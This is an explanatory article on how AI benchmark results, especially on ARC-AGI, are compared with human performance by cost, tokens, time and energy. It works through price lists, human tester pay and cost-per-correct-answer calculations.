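# Compute cost versus human effort on reasoning benchmarks: how AI and people are compared

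## What is compared: tokens, money, time and energy

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers and outside testers use to score artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The score is usually the share of problems a system solves, often shown beside a human baseline, which is how well people did on the same problems. Some benchmarks now also report the resources used to solve the problems. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles, has published costs alongside its scores since March 2025, and it also assigns a cost to human solvers. Other comparisons set a model's output against minutes of human thought, the cost of running it against a wage, or a data centre's electricity use against a brain's energy use. All of these comparisons are meant to show whether the person or the machine solved the problem more efficiently, and the result can change with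 the unit.

### The grid puzzle

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input grid, including its height, its width and the colour of every cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

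In the first generation, ARC-AGI-1, a rule might be as simple as "objects fall down". Puzzles in the second generation, ARC-AGI-2, combine rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes, and fit each one into the hole with the same outline.

Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each test grid, while ARC-AGI-2 allows both people and machines two. ARC Prize (2025) keeps the second attempt because the examples in some puzzles fit more than one rule. A cost "per task" covers both attempts.

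These puzzles suit a comparison between people and machines because they require little prior learning. A law exam largely measures how much law the candidate has studied, whereas an ARC puzzle requires no language or facts, only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that objects persist and that some things act towards goals, and a grasp of small numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so in principle nobody can practise for it. There is some evidence that people's backgrounds make little difference to how well they do. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public and found no clear relationship between their results and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background.

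### From tokens to a cost per correct answer

A person sees a grid of coloured squares, while a language model typically reads the same grid as rows of digits, split into tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Providers bill by the token. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens, cached input (text the system has recently processed and can reuse at lower cost) and output tokens.

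When current models work on a hard puzzle, most of their output is reasoning tokens, which they produce before the answer to try out ideas. OpenAI bills these tokens at the output rate, although the customer never sees them, and says a problem can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A setting called reasoning effort, which on some models runs from "none" to "max", controls how much the model reasons.

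In late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page has the same two prices. Suppose a puzzle takes up 4,000 input tokens and the model writes 20,000, nearly all of them reasoning:

- 4,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.032
- 20,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.80

Each attempt costs about 83 cents, almost all of it for reasoning, which is also the hardest part of the cost to predict. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Google models solved the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with very different amounts of reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, the version that reasons at greater length, used 138,000. At the price used above, $40 per million tokens, which is not Google's price, that reasoning would cost less than half a cent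 for Pro and $5.52 for Deep Think.

Lowering a model's effort setting generally makes single puzzles cheaper to run, but GPT-6 Astra cost more at medium effort than at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, in its standard set-up, the model scored 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort and 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort. A plausible reason is that a model that thinks less about each move makes more moves, and each move adds to the cost.

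Failed attempts cost money too. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a buyer needs 1/*p* tries on average to get one right answer, so

$$\text{cost per correct answer} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{p}$$

If each attempt costs 83 cents and half succeed, a correct answer costs $1.66 on average. A published framework called cost-of-pass builds on the same ratio. It rests on the assumptions that someone can recognise a correct answer and that failures are due to chance, so another try could succeed. A model that always solves half the puzzles and never solves the other half also scores 50%, but retrying won't solve the rest. For such a model, the ratio still describes past spending (total bill divided by puzzles solved), but it doesn't predict the cost of solving the next puzzle.

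Cost per attempt and cost per correct answer can change by quite different amounts. In late 2025 the company Poetiq released a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro refine its solutions in a loop. A harness is software around a model that passes it the task and carries out its steps. Chollet and colleagues report that the model alone solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task, and that with the harness it solved 54% at $31 per task. Cost per attempt rose 38-fold, while cost per correct answer rose 22-fold, from $2.61 to $57.41. The additional correct answers cost more than either average. Over a hundred tasks, the harness would produce 23 more correct answers for an extra $3,019, or about $131 each.

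All of these figures use list prices, which are not the provider's computing costs. OpenAI sells identical output at several speeds. Background requests that can wait up to eight hours cost 40% less than the standard rate, and the Ultrafast service costs three times the standard rate, so a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $24 as a background request and $120 on Ultrafast. The price may also have to cover training and salaries, or the company may set it below cost to attract customers.

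In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) instead calculate cost from the hardware. They work for Lenovo, which sells such hardware. They estimate that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. They divide the cost per minute, about 38 cents, by the number of tokens the server produces per minute. At a hypothetical speed of 5,000 tokens per second, a million tokens would cost about $1.27, or nearly $13 if the server were idle nine-tenths of the time. An outsider can do this calculation for an open model on a known machine, but for a closed model they would need to know the provider's hardware, its speed and how busy it is.

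Token counts aren't directly comparable between models either, because tokens of different models are not equal units. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison ran the same text through the counters for two successive Claude models and got 5,039 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7. The price per token was the same, so the text cost 46% more as input. Anthropic had told customers to expect an increase of up to 35%. Models also differ in how much computation they use per token, which is presumably part of why OpenAI charges four times as much per token for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6.2 Sol.

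### What a person costs

Human cost is calculated the same way, with minutes in place of tokens and a wage in place of the token price. People take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At an assumed wage of $24 an hour, the cost is 20 cents and $2 per puzzle, respectively. But Chollet and colleagues, in the foundation's own ARC-AGI-2 paper, give an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which lowers the cost to $1.08. People fail some puzzles too, so their cost also needs to be divided by their success rate.

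Human cost can also be measured by what testers were paid, rather than by an estimated wage. For its ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize paid $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game completed. Testers tried about nine games in a session, so the fee was about $12.78 per game before bonuses. At $24 an hour, ten minutes of labour would cost $4. The fee is higher because testers have to travel to a test centre and agree to sit there. ARC Prize says most of the fee pays for time and willingness.

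It also includes an estimate based on the brain's energy use. A brain running at 20 watts for 90 minutes uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents per game. The same ten minutes of play therefore cost $12.78 as a fee, $4 as labour at the assumed wage, and 0.067 cents as brain energy, so the fee is about 19,000 times the energy cost.

ARC Prize calls the brain's energy "a closer proxy to compare with AI", which seems right only if the AI side is also measured in electricity. A token price also covers chips, buildings and staff, so comparing it with the cost of the brain's energy counts those expenses on the AI side only. The accounting boundary, the line between what a figure counts and what it leaves out, is particularly hard to draw for energy.

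### An invented example

In this example, a person and a model attempt the same puzzle, with made-up figures for both. The person spends five minutes on it at $24 an hour and solves such puzzles 80% of the time. The model costs 83 cents, as above, takes two minutes and solves 50%. Its chips use 10 watt-hours per attempt. The person's energy use includes only the brain's 20 watts.

| Invented figures | Person | Model |
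|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $2.00 | $0.83 |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per correct answer | $2.50 | $1.66 |
| Time per correct answer | 6.25 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Energy per correct answer | 2.1 watt-hours | 20 watt-hours |

The model is cheaper and faster, but the person uses about a tenth of the energy and is right more often. The cost comparison also depends on the person's wage. If the wage drops below about $16 an hour, the person becomes cheaper than the model.

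### Efficiency in Chollet's sense

The main argument for printing a cost beside a score comes from Chollet's 2019 paper, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Chollet wanted to separate intelligence from skill. A chess program can play brilliantly because its builders put chess knowledge into it or let it practise without limit, and neither shows that it could pick up a different game. On this definition, the more intelligent of two systems is the one that reaches a given skill from less prior knowledge and less experience, on tasks it could not prepare for. In outline, *On the Measure of Intelligence* averages the following quantity over a range of tasks:

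$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty as amounts of information, based on the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program already supplied by the system's starting state. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, as a share of the program's length, so repeating a lesson the learner has already absorbed adds nothing. Generalization difficulty is the share that remains unexplained given the starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. If that simplest program also solves the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit. The full formula also weights each task by its value and each possible course of training by its probability.

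No general method can compute the shortest program, so ARC serves as a practical substitute. It tries to keep the denominator constant by giving every solver the same few examples and assuming only core knowledge.

The fraction in Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence does not include money, time or energy. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but sets them aside as less useful for AI research at the time. Later, when ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize wrote that what matters is how efficiently abilities are "acquired and deployed", and it chose cost as the measure most directly comparable between people and AI. Including deployment extends the 2019 definition considerably, but there was a practical reason for it. With unlimited resources, a program could find the right grid by trying out rules blindly, and a cost figure would expose this. In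 the first ARC competition, in 2020, the entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by variations on brute-force search.

A cost figure doesn't show how much experience a system had before it attempted a puzzle. CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts each puzzle with an untrained network and learns from that puzzle alone. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, so it is slow but has almost no experience. Large commercial models are faster and have much more experience. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it, which strongly suggests that its training included ARC data. Such training can reduce the cost of solving the next puzzle, but the cost reported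 for that attempt doesn't include the training.

Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads Chollet's comparison as one of data efficiency and warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes a rival measure that divides the useful structure a system gains while learning by the energy it dissipates as work, in bits per joule. By that measure, a model that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, however well it solves puzzles, so the measure could not rank the solvers in the table above either.

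ARC Prize has since partly returned to measuring experience. On ARC-AGI-3, it scores players by how few moves they need, because each move gives them experience with the game, and it reports the cost in dollars separately.

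## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1: one test run, several prices

ARC Prize has considered cost since December 2024, when it tested a preview of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The preview, now called o3-preview, solved 75.7% of ARC-AGI-1 at one setting and 87.5% at a far more expensive one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had solved 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" but not yet economical, because a person would solve the puzzles for "roughly $5 per task".

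ARC Prize has priced o3's single test run three times. The price of the cheaper setting went from about $20 a puzzle to $200, then down to $26.

### The two settings

The main test used 100 semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize has never published them, but it has sent them to AI companies' servers, so they could have leaked. A second test used the 400 public evaluation puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model with either 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle, where a sample is one complete pass at the puzzle.

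| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score, 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score, 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens in total | 111 million | 9.5 billion |

On the semi-private puzzles, the model used about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the larger run amounted to repeating the smaller one about 170 times. It took only about 11 times as long, presumably because many samples ran in parallel. On the public set, the model used about 46,000 tokens per sample at the small setting and about 23,000 at the large one, a difference ARC Prize doesn't explain.

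Chollet could only guess what the system did with all this text. He thought it might have searched through many chains of reasoning, including dead ends, while another model judged which ones looked promising. OpenAI did disclose that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, a separate and easier set.

### Three price lists

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model had no price of its own, and ARC Prize has had to use other prices. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first published figure on the day of the announcement, $6,677 for the six-sample run on the 400 public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, which works out to $60 per million. ARC Prize withheld the cost of the 1,024-sample run because OpenAI had not settled its pricing, but said the run took roughly 172 times as much computing. Willison multiplied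 $6,677 by 172 and got $1,148,444 for the public set. At $60 per million, the token count that ARC Prize now lists would give about half that, $570,000.

In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model. That put the six-sample run at about $200 a puzzle, or $600 per million tokens. On December 10, 2025 it switched again, to the $80 per million that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. Here is the semi-private test at all three rates, worked out from the token counts:

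| Price list | Per million tokens | 6 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 (o3-pro) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

(ARC Prize's table has $26 where its text has $27. The exact figure is $26.80.)

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* covered the March change, reporting that the estimate for the larger run had gone from around $3,000 a puzzle to possibly $30,000. Those figures match the first two rows, but the headline is misleading. ARC Prize had moved to a price list ten times as high, and nobody had learned anything new about what the model took to run.

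The choice of price list also affects whether the score qualifies for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. ARC Prize accepted the 75.7% because the run cost less than the $10,000 limit. The 100 puzzles cost $2,680 at o3-pro prices, which is within the limit, but $20,100 at o1-pro prices, at which the score would not have qualified.

ARC Prize's current table still mixes two of the lists. Dividing each row's total cost by its tokens gives:

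- semi-private, 6 samples: $2,680 ÷ 33.5 million = $80 per million
- semi-private, 1,024 samples: $456,000 ÷ 5.7 billion = $80 per million
- public, 6 samples: $66,772 ÷ 111 million = $602 per million
- public, 1,024 samples: $760,000 ÷ 9.5 billion = $80 per million

The inconsistent figure is almost exactly ten times Willison's $6,677, so it looks as if ARC Prize updated that row in March 2025 and missed it in December. At $80 per million tokens, the run cost $8,880, or $22 a puzzle, but the table lists $167. A reader would conclude that public puzzles cost six times as much to solve as semi-private ones, when the model used fewer tokens per puzzle on the public set.

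### What the last 11.8 points cost

Token counts don't depend on a price list, so they are better than dollar figures for judging the gain from extra samples. Raising the score from 75.7% to 87.5% took 170 times as many tokens. The six-sample run used about 443,000 tokens for each puzzle it solved. The larger run solved 11.8 more puzzles out of the hundred and used 5.67 billion more tokens, or 480 million for each additional puzzle. At o3-pro prices, each additional puzzle would cost about $38,000.

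Returns this poor are normal when a system improves its score by searching longer. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) had already examined a method by Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs per puzzle and chose among them by how well they reproduced the examples. It scored 43% on the semi-private set. They estimated that such a method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, which would cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles. In their view, a score now reflects both the method and its budget.

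Whether o3-preview was more efficient than Greenblatt's method depends on which prices are used. At o3-pro prices, its larger run cost $456,000, several times less than the estimate for Greenblatt's method. At o1-pro prices, the run cost $3.4 million and had little or no cost advantage.

### Where the $5 came from

The human cost is less well documented. After "roughly $5 per task", Chollet added "(we know, we did that)" but didn't name a study, and a few studies could be the one he meant.

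One is a pair of testers who tried the original private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that the two scored 97% and 98%, and that together they solved every puzzle. The report doesn't include the testers' pay or describe who they were. Their hundred puzzles were also different from the hundred used to test o3-preview, and Chollet and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the various sets aren't equally hard for people.

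Another possible source is the testing for ARC-AGI-2, in which ARC Prize paid people $5 for every puzzle they solved. That payment matches the number exactly, and I think it is the most likely source.

But those testers also received a fee for turning up. ARC Prize later included that fee and put the human cost at $17, so the $5 figure would leave out most of what ARC Prize spent.

The third candidate is the largest study of people on ARC-AGI-1, though its pay doesn't fit. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,729 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers typically got five random puzzles, either from the 400 training puzzles or the 400 harder public evaluation ones. They drew each answer by clicking on a grid and described the rule in words. They had three tries per puzzle and learned after each one whether it was right. Workers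 were paid $10, or $2 a puzzle, plus a $1 bonus if they had solved and adequately described one puzzle picked at random.

About ten workers tried each evaluation puzzle. On average they solved 47.8% on the first try, 60.2% within two tries and 64.2% within three. A third of the workers solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. About a quarter quit early. Counting their remaining puzzles as failures would lower the three-try average to 55.9%, and counting them as solved would raise it to 68.9%.

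For 97.8% of the evaluation puzzles, at least one of the ten or so workers found the answer within two tries. LeGris and colleagues treat this as a better measure of what people can do than the average scores, which are much lower. They warn that the averages come from internet workers paid at one rate, and that paying only for correct answers might have changed them.

The sessions on evaluation puzzles lasted 29 minutes on average, so workers earned about $21 an hour and spent nearly six minutes on each puzzle, including the instructions. ARC Prize later gave a time of 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, less than a tenth as long. Workers spent much of their time drawing and writing. When they solved a puzzle, their pauses of five seconds or more, a rough measure of thinking, totaled 1 minute 37 seconds per attempt.

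ARC Prize's March 2025 table lists two human scores for ARC-AGI-1, 98% for a panel and 64.2% for the average person. The 64.2% is evidently H-ARC's average with three tries, although ARC Prize describes the table's scores as two-try results, and H-ARC's two-try average is 60.2%. The source of the 98% is less clear. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to the better of the two private-set testers. But according to ARC Prize's note, the panel worked on public puzzles, and H-ARC's pooled score on those was 97.8%, which also rounds to 98%.

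So it is unclear which score to pair with the $5. If ARC Prize paid $5 only for solved puzzles, that is already the cost per correct answer. If it paid $5 per attempt, a correct answer cost $5.10 from someone who solves 98% of puzzles and $8.31 from someone who solves 60.2%.

### People and o3-preview on the same puzzles

H-ARC and ARC Prize both used the 400 public evaluation puzzles, so their results allow a closer comparison than the $5 figure does. The table below uses two-try scores for people, H-ARC's base pay without the bonus, and o3-pro prices for the model, with the mispriced row corrected.

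| 400 public puzzles | Solved | Cost per puzzle | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 60.2% | $2.00 | $3.32 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 82.8% | $22.20 | $26.81 |
| About ten crowd workers, pooled | 97.8% | $20.60 | $21.06 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 91.5% | $1,900 | $2,077 |

In December 2024, the model already solved considerably more puzzles than the average crowd worker, but at eight times the cost per correct answer. Ten workers together did better than the six-sample run for slightly less money. This somewhat overstates the workers' performance, because a puzzle counts as solved if any of the ten got it right, and a buyer without the answer key would have to choose among their grids.

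The cost comparison depends more on the price list than on the choice of human baseline. At o1-pro prices, the six-sample run costs about 60 times as much per correct answer as a crowd worker.

### How far the cost has fallen

For a while, the system behind the December result was not for sale. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and OpenAI said it would not offer the preview's level of computing. The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That score probably overstates how it would have done on a full run, because ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more often correct.

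Later that year, cheaper models came close to o3-preview's six-sample score of 75.7%. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored about 68% at about $1 a puzzle, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.7% at 51 cents. GPT-5 scored ten points lower than o3-preview at about a fiftieth of the cost.

The larger run's score became much cheaper to reach in December 2025. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a newsletter article, compares the run's cost of roughly $4,500 a puzzle with $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which ARC Prize had scored at 90.5%. The cost fell about 390-fold in a year, but that figure depends on ARC Prize's price list, which had changed that same month. The fall would have been about 2,900-fold with the o1-pro prices and about 290-fold with the original $60 rate.

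The standard version of GPT-5.2 was probably cheaper still. LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI* lists it at 86.2%, close to the larger run's 87.5%. That page doesn't give its ARC-AGI-1 cost, but the LessWrong post gives $1.90 a puzzle for GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are easier, so they should have cost no more than that, assuming both scores come from the same effort setting. On that assumption, the cost fell at least 2,400-fold, and by the end of 2025 a model was both cheaper and more accurate than H-ARC's average worker.

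These multiples are so large partly because the starting point was a run in which OpenAI used 170 times as many tokens as in the six-sample run to gain 11.8 points. Compared with the six-sample run at $27, GPT-5.2 was about 14 times cheaper and scored ten points higher, which is still a big improvement for one year but a much smaller one.

### Cheaper tokens or fewer tokens

The price of solving a puzzle can fall because tokens cost less or because the model uses fewer of them. Available prices allow a rough bound on each effect for GPT-5.2. LLM Stats lists its input price as $1.75 per million tokens. If OpenAI had billed every token at that rate, $1.90 would have bought only 1.09 million tokens, while o3's 1,024-sample run used 57 million per puzzle. GPT-5.2 therefore needed at least 52 times fewer tokens. Cheaper tokens would account for at most the remaining factor of 46, because most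 of the tokens were output, for which OpenAI charges more.

The same bound is uninformative for the six-sample run, which used only 335,000 tokens per puzzle. Cheaper tokens could explain most of the saving in that run.

Prices per token for OpenAI's top models have fallen much less than the cost of reaching a given score. ARC Prize first priced o3-preview at $60 per million tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $40. The price per token can also rise without raising the cost of a task. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a third of the tokens in Artificial Analysis' coding tests, so a task cost about the same.

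Training on ARC data may also be part of why newer models need fewer tokens. ARC Prize (2025) believes that recent models have partly overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but it can't tell whether developers did this on purpose or how much it raised the scores. o3-preview was also trained on ARC puzzles, so the problem affects both its results and those of the newer models, to an unknown degree.

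Training is easier to include in the cost of small purpose-built systems. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. It learns from the training puzzles and from the worked examples in the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The 67 cents covers training and all 400 public evaluation puzzles, which is less than a fifth of a cent per puzzle. The network solves 44% of the puzzles, a smaller share than H-ARC's average worker solved on the first try.

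## ARC-AGI-2: how people came to cost $17 a puzzle

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize ran its own tests on people instead of relying on outside studies such as H-ARC. When it launched the benchmark in March 2025, it listed a human panel at 100% and $17 a puzzle, and an OpenAI model at an estimated 4% and $200. The $17 is roughly what it cost to get people to attend in person and pay them for the puzzles they solved. Paying an ordinary wage for only the minutes they worked would cost less than $2 a puzzle. By July 2026 at the latest, a model that scored about as well as the average tester cost less per puzzle than any of these figures.

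### The test sessions

Chollet and colleagues describe three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025. The 407 participants attended 515 sessions, so some came more than once. Up to 34 people at a time sat at computers in a conference room, each working alone. They filled in a short survey, did a tutorial and then got puzzles in random order. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved.

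Some puzzles have more than one test grid, and a tester had to get all of them right. The paper calls each test grid and its hidden answer a test pair. Of the puzzles tested, 68% had one pair, 29% had two and 3% had three, an average of about 1.35 pairs per puzzle. The testers made 13,405 attempts at pairs, of which 8,277 (62%) were successful.

That success rate probably understates what these people could do. Viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping one after ten seconds counted as a failure. The pay encouraged skipping, according to the LessWrong post on the human baseline. Testers had a fixed 90 minutes and received $5 per solution, so they earned the most by leaving hard puzzles quickly.

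### Reconstructing the $17

ARC Prize says that it based the $17 on the fee and the bonus, but it doesn't show the calculation. The study's totals allow a rough reconstruction, per session:

- pairs attempted: 13,405 ÷ 515 = 26.0
- pairs solved: 8,277 ÷ 515 = 16.1
- puzzles solved: 16.1 ÷ 1.35 = 11.9
- bonuses: 11.9 × $5 = about $60
- total pay: $175 with the lowest fee, $210 with the highest
- pay per solved puzzle: $14.66 to $17.60

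An average fee of about $143 would give $17 per puzzle. The true cost was probably a little higher, because a tester who solved only one pair of a two-pair puzzle earned no bonus for it.

So the $17 looks like a cost per correct answer, with failed attempts included. Testers attempted about 19 puzzles per session, which works out to $9 to $11 per attempt. The AI costs in the same table are per attempt. At $200 per attempt and a 4% success rate, o3-preview cost $5,000 per correct answer, nearly 300 times as much as a person. Comparing the $17 directly with the $200 would make the model appear to cost only 12 times as much.

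The totals also include testing done after ARC Prize published the $17 figure, but this probably makes little difference. The launch post already mentions more than 400 testers, and the final count was 407, so the last round can't have added many new people, though some earlier testers may have come back for it.

Much of the $17 is the cost of recruitment. Only 70% of the people who registered turned up, and ARC Prize says it set its payments with turnout in mind. The absentees were presumably not paid, but a lower fee might have reduced turnout further.

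Because the fee is fixed, the cost per puzzle also depends heavily on how many puzzles each tester solves. With a $115 fee plus $5 per solved puzzle, a tester who solves 24 costs $9.79 per puzzle, and one who solves six costs $24.17. Chollet and colleagues found that faster testers also tended to be more accurate, which widens the spread.

The launch table also lists $17 beside the human scores for ARC-AGI-1. The figure doesn't apply there, because those scores came from other people, including H-ARC's crowd workers, who earned far less.

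### Paying only for the minutes worked

ARC Prize wrote at launch that the "true limit" for people was probably $2 to $5 a puzzle, but that it reported $17 to reflect the data it had collected. It didn't explain the lower range. Paying testers only for the time they spent on puzzles would give a similar figure. The fee works out to between $77 and $100 an hour, so the average of 2.7 minutes per completed puzzle would cost $3.45 to $4.50.

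The time per puzzle is uncertain too, and an ordinary wage, here $24 an hour again, lowers the cost much further:

| Time per puzzle | At $24 an hour | At the fee's hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 minutes, as the ARC-AGI-2 paper has it | $1.08 | $3.45–4.50 |
| 3.6 minutes, if the 2.7 is per test pair | $1.46 | $4.66–6.07 |
| 5 minutes, from the later ARC-AGI-3 paper | $2.00 | $6.39–8.33 |

The second row covers the possibility that the 2.7-minute average is for pairs, as are the ARC-AGI-2 paper's median times of 2.3 minutes for all attempts and 2.2 for successful ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper's figure of 300 seconds may include the survey, the tutorial and breaks, since dividing the whole 90 minutes by the 19 or so puzzles attempted gives about 280 seconds.

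The costs in the table exclude failed attempts. Failed attempts took about as long as successful ones, so dividing each cost by the 62% success rate gives a reasonable estimate of the cost per solved puzzle, from $1.74 at the low end of the table to $13.44 at the high end. This range is nearly eightfold even though the people and the puzzles are the same.

The right figure depends on what the buyer needs. A company that already employs people at $24 an hour would pay about $2 per solved puzzle. A laboratory that has to recruit 34 people for an in-person session at short notice would pay about $17. Once those people are there, each additional solved puzzle costs a $5 bonus. Chollet and colleagues say they tested more puzzles than they needed partly because adding them was cheap.

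### What the 100% means

The 100% human score means that at least two people solved each puzzle in the benchmark's evaluation sets. No individual tester is known to have scored 100%. ARC Prize discarded the puzzles that fewer than two people solved, more than 300 by the LessWrong post's count, so the panel would have scored 100% regardless of how people did on the original pool.

A puzzle can also pass this filter by luck. Suppose that only one person in nine is able to solve a certain puzzle, and that nine people picked at random try it. The chance that two or more of them solve it is

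$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^9 - 9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} \cdot \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^8 \approx 0.26$$

so about a quarter of such puzzles would get in, even though most people can't do them.

The launch table did include a second human row, with an average score of 60%, but it doesn't specify which puzzles that covers. The paper gives 66% of test pairs, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. The LessWrong post argues that easy training puzzles raise the 75% figure, and recalculates the average for the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to test the models. It estimates from a chart that about 4.8 people solved each of those puzzles, and uses ARC Prize's figure of nine or ten people trying each one, which gives an average of at most 53%.

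The 53% depends on how many people tried each puzzle, which is uncertain. The whole study recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 different pairs, an average of only 7.3 per pair. If the semi-private puzzles had the same average, 4.8 solvers would mean a success rate of 66%. The average tester's score on the puzzles the models face is therefore between about 50% and 66%, and ARC Prize's 60% is a reasonable middle value.

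ARC Prize defines the gap between people and AI as the set of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and says that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when no such tasks are left. It therefore needs to know whether ordinary people can solve each puzzle. An average score doesn't establish this, so ARC Prize leads with the panel result. Chollet and colleagues, in their report on the 2025 contest, take that result as proof that people with no training can solve every puzzle. The two-person rule supports this claim reasonably well, but it gives much less support to the word "easy", since a puzzle that only two people in nine can solve is hard for most people.

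The $17 is about what one correct answer from an average tester cost, so it belongs in the 60% row, not with the panel's 100%. The panel score required two solutions to every puzzle, which would cost at least $34 per puzzle. Paying all nine or ten people who tried a puzzle would cost roughly $80 to $110.

Pooling would raise a model's score as well. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists results for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at three effort settings. At maximum effort, the model solved 18 of the first 30 public puzzles on the list. Counting every puzzle solved at any of the three settings raises the total to 21. A like-for-like comparison would set a panel of people against a panel of models, or one person against one run.

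### AI scores and costs since the launch

The first AI figures for ARC-AGI-2 were estimates. ARC Prize estimated o3-preview's 4% score from ARC-AGI-1 puzzles carried over into the new set, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise. The $200 figure is based on o1-pro's prices. At the later o3-pro prices, a correct answer would cost about $670.

Here is how scores and costs developed from there, with the cost per correct answer worked out from each pair:

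| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3-preview (estimate) | 4% | $200 | $5,000 |
| March 2025 | ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 3% | $0.25 | $8.33 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, 2025 contest winner | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | $57.41 |
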